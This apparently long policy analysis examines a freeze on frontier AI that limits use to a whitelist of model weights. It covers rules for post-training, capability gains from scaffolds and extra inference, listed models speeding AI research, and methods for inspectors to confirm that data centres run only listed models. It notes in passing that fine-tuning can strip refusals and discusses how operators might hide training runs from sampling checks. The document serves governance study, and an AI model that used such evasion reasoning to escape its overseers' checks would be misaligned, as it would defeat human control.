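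Some flaws do not justify removing a model immediately. If a model gives poor advice about pensions, for example, the authority could give customers six months to switch. Removing an open-weight model from the list also does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### When a model is still the same model

An authority can identify a model's exact weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file of weights. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a different one. Anyone with the file can therefore check it against the published list, but it is much harder to confirm that a data centre is running that file.

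A product name would be too vague to identify a listed model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two saved versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. An entry that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" would not settle which version data centres could run.

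A hash has the opposite problem. It can't be used to tell a trivial change to the weights from a large one, so the authority must decide which changes to allow. The table compares a strict rule, a lenient rule and the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft.

| Change to a listed model | Strict rule | Lenient rule | MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the weights | Banned, unless the compressed copy is also on the list | Allowed if inspectors can reproduce the copy | Allowed, because simple rounding is not training |
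| Fixing the software around the model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Banned | Allowed after tests | Allowed, with approval above 10^22 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning the model for a customer | Banned | Allowed for approved purposes | Allowed, with approval above 10^22 FLOP |

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four. The compressed copy behaves much like the original, perhaps slightly worse, but has a different hash. Inspectors could repeat the conversion on the listed weights and check that they get the same file. There seems to be little reason to forbid compression, and allowing it would become more useful during a long freeze, since new chips may need the weights in a different number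 format.

Security fixes often don't change the weights. If a bug lets one customer read another's conversations, engineers can repair the software around the model, which even a strict rule would allow. But if users find a prompt that gets a listed model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may want to train the model to refuse. A strict rule would ban the retrained model, while a lenient one would let the authority test it and replace the old hash on the list with the new one. The tests would have to confirm that the developer had not also made the model more capable.

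Customers fine-tune models for their own work. A law firm might train model A on its past contracts. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so allowing it for law firms could also help people who want a less cautious model. Many customers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. This leaves the original file and its approved hash unchanged, so inspectors would have to check everything the chips load.

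MIRI's limit depends only on the size of the training run, so no one has to judge the run's purpose. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so a developer could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 170 billion tokens before reaching 10^23 FLOP, and on about 17 billion without anyone's approval. This is generous, since training a model to refuse requests or to draft contracts usually takes far less.

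Small training runs can make a model considerably better. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for two small open-weight models on each model's own best attempts at planning trips. The smaller model, with 4 billion weights, learned from 82 attempts, and its score on 72 unseen tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The larger one, with 9 billion weights, learned from 98 attempts and rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Even at a generous guess of 10 million training tokens per attempt, the smaller model's run would have used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of MIRI's limit.

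Frontier models have already had a lot of post-training, so they may gain less from more of it. In Ord's account, xAI post-trained Grok 4 with about 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, without making it much better. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how much post-training improves a model. MIRI's limit would prevent another run like Grok 4's but allow many small, effective ones.

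### How an unchanged model becomes more capable

Even a strict rule leaves people free to improve the software around a model's weights. This software, often called a scaffold or harness, can give the model tools, a memory and several attempts at a task. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticises the EU's AI Act for covering "models" when systems and agents built on them may become the greater source of risk. A whitelist of weights has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover what people build around them.

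Before they trained any adapters, Tian and colleagues measured how much a better scaffold could help the same two models. They had another AI model rewrite the scaffold repeatedly and kept the changes that helped on 48 development tasks. On the 72 unseen tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 and the larger one's from 0.32 to 0.44, about as much as they did with the adapters. The most useful additions were new tools, a record of the task so far and a file of lessons from earlier attempts. On a separate web-browsing test, the score rose by 0.09, mainly because the scaffold showed the model two pages of its history instead of one.

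The method did not always work. Of nine such experiments on eight models, five produced gains of 0.05 to 0.14 and three produced none. Other results vary just as widely. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a tool that automatically improves scaffolds raised success from 53% to 62% on GAIA2, a test of AI agents, and from 40% to 50% on a test of command-line work. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), a tuned scaffold raised accuracy on unseen search tasks only from 26.8% to 28.6%. The same scaffold helped GPT-5.5 more, adding 4 percentage points, although its designers had tuned it for a different model.

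Some published gains from scaffolds are probably too high. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers often tune a scaffold on the tasks they later use to measure it. It also cites evidence that tuning does not reliably beat giving the original system more attempts with the same computing power.

A regulator would also want to know whether a scaffold reveals an ability the model already had or adds a new one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a way to study this by comparing how often the model solves a task at least once in a given number of attempts with the old scaffold and with the new one. If the model succeeds with the old scaffold after enough attempts, a thorough safety test could have found the ability before the model was listed. If it succeeds only with the new scaffold, the original test could not have detected the ability.

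Owners can also give a model more computing power for each task. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used earlier cybersecurity results from an overlapping group of ten models. They allowed 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, compared with about 64,000 in typical published tests, and 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with the typical one million. In the main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers, and software summarised its earlier work when that work became too long.

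Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on those two tests, as well as on the command-line and cybersecurity tests. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets because they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. In some runs the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, which few real users could do for an open question. Hackers often can provide this feedback, because it is obvious whether an attack has worked.

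In his analysis of what this means for rules based on training, Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing power on a task (inference) improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. If the estimate held across a hundredfold increase in inference, the gain would match that from a 9- to 100-fold increase in pretraining. That is roughly one and a half to three years of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when developers increased pretraining about fivefold a year. However, the estimate dates from 2023 and current models already use a lot of inference, so today's scores probably include part of this gain.

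Ord adds that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in much mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. If each task uses a hundred times the inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. This limit protects society against a sudden surge in the number of highly capable workers, but not against somebody who needs only a few good answers about a chemical or biological weapon.

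An authority could list a model with a maximum amount of inference. Caparelli Piochi would have providers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow for each call to a model, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. But one task may involve hundreds of calls, so a limit per call would not limit the total inference spent on a task. A limit on each customer's total use would work better, though it would also restrict large companies with thousands of harmless tasks. MIRI's draft would restrict research on more efficient inference algorithms, which would slow some of the gains from inference but still let people buy more of it.

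### Listed models that do AI research

Much of AI research is programming and experiments with measurable results, so it has many of the features that make extra inference useful. Models on the list might therefore help develop methods for a successor that no one is yet allowed to train.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much research its agents can do. When researchers gave the agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% in October, up from 23% in March, The Rundown AI reported. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

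The agents' abilities remain uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and credited people with the ideas they sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

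Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads OpenAI's data as evidence against a rapid takeoff. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents can do tasks of only about 12 minutes with 80% reliability, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks had suggested 26.7 hours. This is a useful correction to forecasts, but agents don't need to be that reliable to speed up research. If a person can quickly recognise a failed attempt, a laboratory can run five agents and keep the best result.

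METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Agents also need to choose good experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same second AI model wrote the code in every run. Each run could use up to 40 hours of one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared every model with the best expert on each problem.

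Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the same score with less than half the chip time. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

These problems were easier to measure than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They also looked for original ideas in 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found no component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not have required one.

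A ban on large training runs would do little to stop such experiments. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, 40 hours on one H100 is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of the level at which its draft would begin monitoring. A laboratory could run many of these experiments on clusters too small to require declaration. It is less certain that methods found in such small experiments would also work in a frontier training run.

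MIRI would have governments control inference for models that are dangerous to run. It would also have them control inference for AI that can substantially automate AI development, because better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. "Substantially" has no agreed meaning, but evidence from OpenAI, METR and *TasteVal* suggests the best models of late 2026 are at least close to that point. A freeze that listed all of these models would then need the more invasive controls that MIRI hoped to avoid.

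MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall to a ninth of its original level over a two-year freeze. If listed models helped researchers make these gains twice as fast, it would fall to 1/81, and a secret project would need about a ninth as many chips as it would without the models' help. The effect would probably be smaller if researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs.

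The authority could respond by setting an earlier cut-off date. On four of the *TasteVal* problems, Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was only an eighth as efficient as the later Opus 5.0. More inference would probably close only part of that gap. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is wide enough that there may have been no improvement. An earlier date would therefore slow research considerably, but customers would lose the better models they already use.

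Alternatively, the authority could list recent models and forbid people to use them for AI research. MIRI notes that many companies already monitor requests for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, but says it doesn't know how well such monitoring would work for dangerous research. AI research would be harder to recognise than weapons research, because a request to make a program run faster looks much the same whether the program trains a language model or forecasts the weather. An earlier cut-off date seems safer, at least until someone shows that monitoring works.

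### How a frozen model ages

A frozen model's weights contain no information about events after its training. By 2028, a model from 2026 would lack information about new tax rules, drug warnings and programming language versions. Developers can supply much of this information through retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the user's request. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, so even a strict rule permits it.

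Retrieval works well for missing facts if the search finds the right document, but it is less likely to supply a missing skill. A model can read the manual for a new programming language every time it writes a program, but this takes extra computation and may not make it good at programming in that language. The travel-planning experiments suggest a similar limit. Better scaffolds helped the models avoid repeating themselves and helped the smaller one finish more plans, but they did not reduce the share of attempts that failed because the finished plan was poor. Tian and colleagues conclude that fixing such failures calls for training the weights.

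Security may be a bigger problem than stale knowledge. People who want to misuse a frozen model can study it for years, and any trick that works on one copy works on all of them. Developers would normally fix many of these weaknesses in the next version. Under a strict list, they would have to rely on filters instead. Filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, so developers could keep improving them without changing the listed model.

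However, the best filters are often AI models themselves. Rule 1 of the specimen regime would ban any retrained filter, so the authority would need to exempt small models that only screen requests and answers. A small filter may miss what a much more capable model can express, for example when a user asks for the answer in code. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without a filter.

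Retrieval can make these problems worse because it also gives attackers current information. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model that passes its safety tests on its own. Once the agent has tools and web access, it looks up newly published software flaws and tries one attack after another. A model that was safe when the authority listed it could therefore become dangerous without any change to its weights. The authority would have to retest listed models at regular intervals, using the latest scaffolds and information and the largest inference budgets available to customers.

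## Whether inspectors can tell permitted use from training

Testing a listed model protects people only if data centres run that model and nothing else. Inspectors therefore need inference verification, which means checking that declared chips run only declared models. The inspectors may work for a rival government, and the data centres hold customers' private conversations and some of the world's most valuable model weights, so operators want inspectors to learn only whether the chips ran listed models.

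The least intrusive method is to monitor the chips from outside. Training uses power, memory and network links in characteristic patterns, which software can learn to recognise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated, but that nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, is harder to distinguish from permitted use because it consists largely of inference. Even if the software detected training perfectly, it would not show which model was running.

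A more promising method is to check whether the chips' output came from a listed model, rather than try to recognise training. A listed model's weights never change, so the same request under the same conditions gives the same answer. If inspectors have a reliable record of a request and its answer, they can run the request again on the listed model and compare the answers. A match is strong evidence that the listed model produced the original answer. If the chips were running an unlisted model or training a new one, the listed model would not reproduce their output.

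### Recording the traffic

Naci Cankaya of MIRI designs a complete system based on this idea in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft in which he asks experts to find mistakes. He assumes the worst case, in which the operator's government and all its companies cheat together while the inspectors' government tries to steal the operator's secrets. He also assumes neither side can trust a complex chip from the other. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computers and checks the other's results.

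The operator divides its chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred each, and each group may communicate with the outside only through monitored links. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for any other connection. The rest of the system depends on this boundary because the records are incomplete if any data bypasses the monitored links.

On each link, a network tap copies the passing data and computes hashes of it, the same kind of short string that identifies a model's weights. The inspectors receive only the hashes and cannot work out the data from them. The operator keeps the data and a log of which hashes belong to which request. A simple glass splitter sends the tap's output to both the inspectors and the operator, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.

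The hashes prevent the operator from changing its records without being detected. If inspectors ask about a request from last Tuesday, the operator must produce data that matches Tuesday's hashes, and an edited copy would not match. The inspectors then know that the record is unchanged, but not yet that model A produced the answers in it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the data would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. Privacy is a bigger problem, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data. Those promises would have to change, although the operator might need to keep the records for only a few days.

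### What a random sample can prove

Inspectors cannot check every answer, so they choose some at random after the operator has committed to the records. Suppose a share f of all jobs is illicit and inspectors check n of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a lawful job, so the chance of catching at least one illicit job is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of jobs are illicit and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they check at least one illicit job is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are illicit, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures are about the same for a million jobs as for a billion.

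The formula assumes that:

- the records include every job;
- inspectors choose at random, and the operator cannot predict their choice;
- a check of an illicit job always exposes it.

If a check exposes an illicit job only half the time, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The formula also counts jobs rather than computing power. Inspectors could easily miss one enormous illicit job among a million small ones, so they should divide the work into pieces of similar size before sampling it.

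An operator training on 1% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 12 days. Inspectors making just 25 checks a day would complete 300 in that time and have a 95% chance of catching the operator. Training at a tenth of the speed would not help the operator, because the run would last 120 days and the inspectors would make ten times as many checks.

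Inspectors can catch a large training run without huge samples, but they need complete records and reliable checks, which are much harder to get.

### Re-running the sample

The checks take place in a small guarded room inside the data centre. Inspectors choose which hashes to check and send them in over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching data. The room contains at least three sets of computers with different hardware and software: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks that the data matches the hashes, reruns the request on the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer. No result leaves the room unless all the sets agree, and the inspectors normally learn little more than whether the job passed.

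The heavy computation can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A simpler, trusted computer sends them the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised chip could not copy it.

A pass shows that the declared weights produced the answer. The computers can then hash those weights and check the hash against the whitelist. Cankaya calls this check "unambiguous and deterministic", whereas deciding whether to approve a new model or a customer has misused one takes judgement. For a closed list, inspectors would need only the hashes of the listed weights and of any altered copies the authority allows.

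Getting exactly the same answer twice is hard because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. AI chips add billions of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has spread the model across chips and how many requests run at once.

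Cankaya would have the operator record these details so that the inspectors' computers can repeat the sums in the same order. He has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, using software he has not yet made efficient. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeatable inference, including deliberate randomness in how models choose words, and think relatively straightforward methods can remove each one. Their simplest solution for rounding is to use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. Both approaches look workable, but frontier models are far larger than Qwen3 4B and run across many chips at once.

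A more worrying weakness of the guarded room is that it puts the inspectors' computers together with the operator's weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. He would keep the room very small, perhaps three server racks, so that guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a certain model produced an answer. The proofs take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. But since inspectors need proofs for only a sample of requests, he calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, inspectors could be 95%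 confident that no more than 0.028% of requests were illicit. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs. Proof systems still have trouble reproducing the exact rounding of AI chips, and they usually reveal the model's design, though not its weights.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Re-running the recorded jobs shows that they were lawful but cannot rule out other work on the same chips, so inspectors also compare the recorded work with the chips' total capacity. For example, 1,000 chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the records account for 21,000 chip-hours and the chips were idle for another 2,500, the operator must explain the remaining 500.

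Cankaya only sketches this step and expects to add more when other researchers publish their work. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how hard the chips had worked. They warn that these estimates are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. In the 100,000-chip data centre, even a 1% error could hide enough computing over 12 days for a banned training run. Sampling the records would not reveal this work, because it would not be in them.

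Limiting how much data may enter or leave each group of chips would make the accounting less critical, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than it takes to send text. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes groups of a few dozen chips that share a single slow connection, perhaps as slow as one megabit per second. That is enough for over 100,000 characters of text a second, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take three months to transfer. Loading a listed model of that size would take just as long, so operators would need a separate, supervised way to do it. A limit this low would also rule out most video.

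### Wiping the memory

Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the run has to store its progress somewhere. If inspectors can prove that a group's memory has been wiped, and then watch the operator load only listed weights, any hidden progress is gone. Cankaya treats memory wiping as an optional extra defence.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests, on real equipment, a way for inspectors to check that a computer's memory has been wiped. The inspectors send a random number, from which the operator's computer calculates enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply, which is enough time to look up a stored value but not to recalculate it. In the tests, the computer's main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and recalculating a value took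 at least 65,536 hashes. Correct replies within that time therefore show that the memory is full of the inspectors' data and has no room for anything else.

Amodo Design first tested its wiping method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, clearing more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2-gigabyte memory and an attached disk. It then tested the method on hardware with Nvidia H200 chips. From those results, it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without the disks and could take over 24 hours with them. These estimates correct the firm's original calculation, which left out part of a security requirement.

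The disks take so long because they slow down as they fill. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 4% of that over a full terabyte. If operators kept the disks outside the trays, a daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 3% of their computing time, which seems bearable. However, nobody has measured either figure on a GB200, and the estimate leaves out the time inspectors would spend checking the replies.

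### How ready the methods are

Cankaya's design mainly uses network taps and re-running computations. Baker and colleagues compare six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone.

| Layer | What it uses | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records that the chips produce themselves | Partly available, but not secure enough | May require replacing millions of chips |
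| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Needs development, but can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power readings and re-run samples | Needs development, but can be added to existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
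| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The verification layers that could start soonest depend on people disclosing what they know. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many people. But a secret project might need far fewer people now that AI does much of the programming. Harack and colleagues also doubt that whistleblower programmes would work for military or other secret government projects, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. These programmes seem more likely to expose a company cheating its own government than a government cheating its rivals.

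The technical layers need more time. Harack and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic, at least about telling training from inference. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can easily spread training across many small sites. They think engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, but that new security features inside chips would take several years to become common. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one such feature, a built-in meter for computation, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

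Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total cost. Cankaya thinks the monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts would be worth about $600 billion. Equipment to monitor all of them should then cost less than $60 billion, and ideally less than $6 billion. Research spending has been far smaller. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main hardware approaches, and expected another $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025.

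Some of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies monitor traffic with network taps, but Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that does the hashing his design requires. By the second half of 2026, engineers were testing larger parts of the system together. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. That team's findings will be more informative than the estimates above, because most of these methods have never been tested against a determined opponent.

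A freeze that began in the next year would have to rely on cruder methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors with more physical access can often make up for missing technology. They could live near the data centres, look at code and watch the operators load the models. Companies would probably accept their own government's inspectors more readily than a rival's, so a freeze within one country could start sooner.

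### Who judges a false alarm

A check can fail even when nobody has cheated, because a chip made an error, the operator recorded the wrong software version, or the inspectors' own program has a fault. Chip errors are rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found roughly one to 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Mistakes in software and records are probably much more common, but nobody will know how common until engineers have run a complete system for some time.

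Larger samples produce more false alarms. If one lawful job in 100,000 fails a check by mistake, 300 checks a day will produce about one false alarm a year, and a million checks a day will produce about ten a day. Small samples can catch a large training run, so inspectors have good reason not to check far more jobs than they need to.

Inspectors cannot always resolve an alarm by rerunning the job. If the operator's chip made the original error, the recorded answer will never match the rerun. Inspectors can learn more by checking other jobs that ran on the same chips at about the same time. An isolated error will probably not recur, whereas an unlisted model would keep producing answers that don't match.

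Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If the data matches but the answer does not, somebody must investigate. If the three sets of computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the room and somebody must investigate the disagreement. He leaves open who investigates and what happens next, because those questions are partly political. He says the two sides must agree beforehand on a procedure under which the operator reveals more and more until everyone can tell a fault from a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

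Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control treaties. If that fails, inspectors could examine the suspicious site or group of chips more intensively than would be practical everywhere. The inconvenience would give the operator a reason to keep accurate records.

The choice of inspectors affects how much each side trusts the result. Inspectors from a neutral country have less reason to steal secrets or invent violations, but they take longer to organise and lack the intelligence services of the United States or China. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to do interviews.

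Somebody must also decide whether the service keeps running during an investigation. Switching off only the suspicious group of chips would do much less harm than closing the whole site, and the operator could move customers to other groups while inspectors reviewed its records.

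## Supply, prices and competition under a closed list

A freeze would give inspectors much more inference to check, because companies would use their training chips to serve customers instead. Ord notes that a company can use the chips that trained a frontier model to run a vast number of copies of it, which Amodei has put in the millions. More copies should mean lower prices, at least at first. But a closed list also keeps out cheaper new models and new competitors, and over a few years that could matter more than the extra chips.

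### How much capacity a freeze would release

Suppose a company uses 50 of its 100 chips for research and 50 for customers, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. If the freeze ends all its model development, it can serve twice as many requests. If the freeze bans only frontier training runs, the gain could be far smaller, because most research computing goes into experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of research computing at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and that OpenAI's share was similar. At 12%, the ban would free six of the 100 chips and raise capacity for customers by 12%. The company would probably free more, since it would have less reason to run experiments for a model it could not train.

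Anthropic would have gained more than OpenAI from a complete stop in 2025. It spent about one and a half times as much on research computing as on inference, so using all of its research computing to serve customers would have multiplied its inference capacity by about 2.5.

The worldwide effect would be smaller. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If those five used 45% and devoted half of that to research, stopping that research entirely would add about 30% to the computing power available for everything else. The world's inference capacity more than triples each year, so this increase equals about two and a half months of ordinary growth.

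Much of the extra capacity would also come at quiet times. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. If 70 of a company's 100 chips serve customers at midday and 30 at night, ending training would free 30 chips at midday and 70 at night. Customers who can wait, such as an insurer that has a model read the day's claims overnight, would gain most.

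### Current capacity and demand

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the length of each request, because when a model works through a large codebase, the chips must repeatedly retrieve from memory what it has already processed. The paper estimates demand from rough proxies, such as Google's traffic and AI use by engineers at Apple and Meta.

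The table also lists the world's total stock of AI chips, from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's separate estimate of that stock's growth.

| Measure | Estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, January 2026 | Over 15 million H100-equivalents | About 3× in 2025 |
| Output of the newest Nvidia chips, with 8,000 tokens of input per request | 20 billion tokens a second | 3.4× |
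| Output of the same chips, with 128,000 tokens of input per request | 500 million tokens a second | 3.4× |
| Demand at current prices | 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second | About 10× |

The chips can easily meet demand for short requests, but may already be too few for the long ones that AI agents make. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is faster than the table suggests but much slower than the growth in demand.

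If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, customers would use up even a doubling of capacity in about eight months. Demand would probably slow during a freeze, though, because better models attract some of the new customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that nobody has worked out how much of the growth came from better models and how much from people finding uses for the ones they had. Use of existing models still has room to grow, since only about 47% of software developers used AI every day in mid-2025, according to a survey that Epoch AI cites.

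### Chip orders and data centres

AI companies have committed money on the assumption that demand will keep growing. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

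A freeze would let some companies postpone orders at once. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so doubling its capacity for customers would cover about six months of growth. After that, orders would depend on how quickly people found new uses for old models. Financing could fail sooner. In June, Epoch AI found that five of the biggest spenders, including Microsoft and Amazon, were on track by the third quarter to invest more than their operations brought in. They need outside money to keep building at this pace, and lenders who were counting on better models might not provide it.

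Chipmakers could suffer even if orders held steady. TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Factories that TSMC planned for that growth would be underused if customers bought the same amount every quarter.

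Existing data centres would keep running through a slump because most of their cost is already paid. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over five years, the building cost comes to $7.6 billion a year, so operating costs are about a tenth of the annual total. An owner with no better use for the site would rather rent it out for $2 billion a year than close it, but nobody would build another at that price.

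Cheap capacity of this kind would not last through a long freeze. Owners would not replace worn-out chips until prices again covered the full cost. Governments might also limit new factories. The treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It presume approval for sales of AI chips between member countries, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years.

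### Why prices might not fall

AI is getting cheaper mostly because developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Terra, a mid-sized model that performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price ($15 per million output tokens instead of $30). If a whitelist had closed in May, customers would have kept paying for GPT-5.5, the larger model, which had come out in April.

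Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A freeze would preserve only the savings from better chips and more efficient software. In the year to November, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work, a useful saving but far short of ninefold. After a year of freeze, an answer of a given quality might cost less than it does today but still several times what it would have cost if training had continued.

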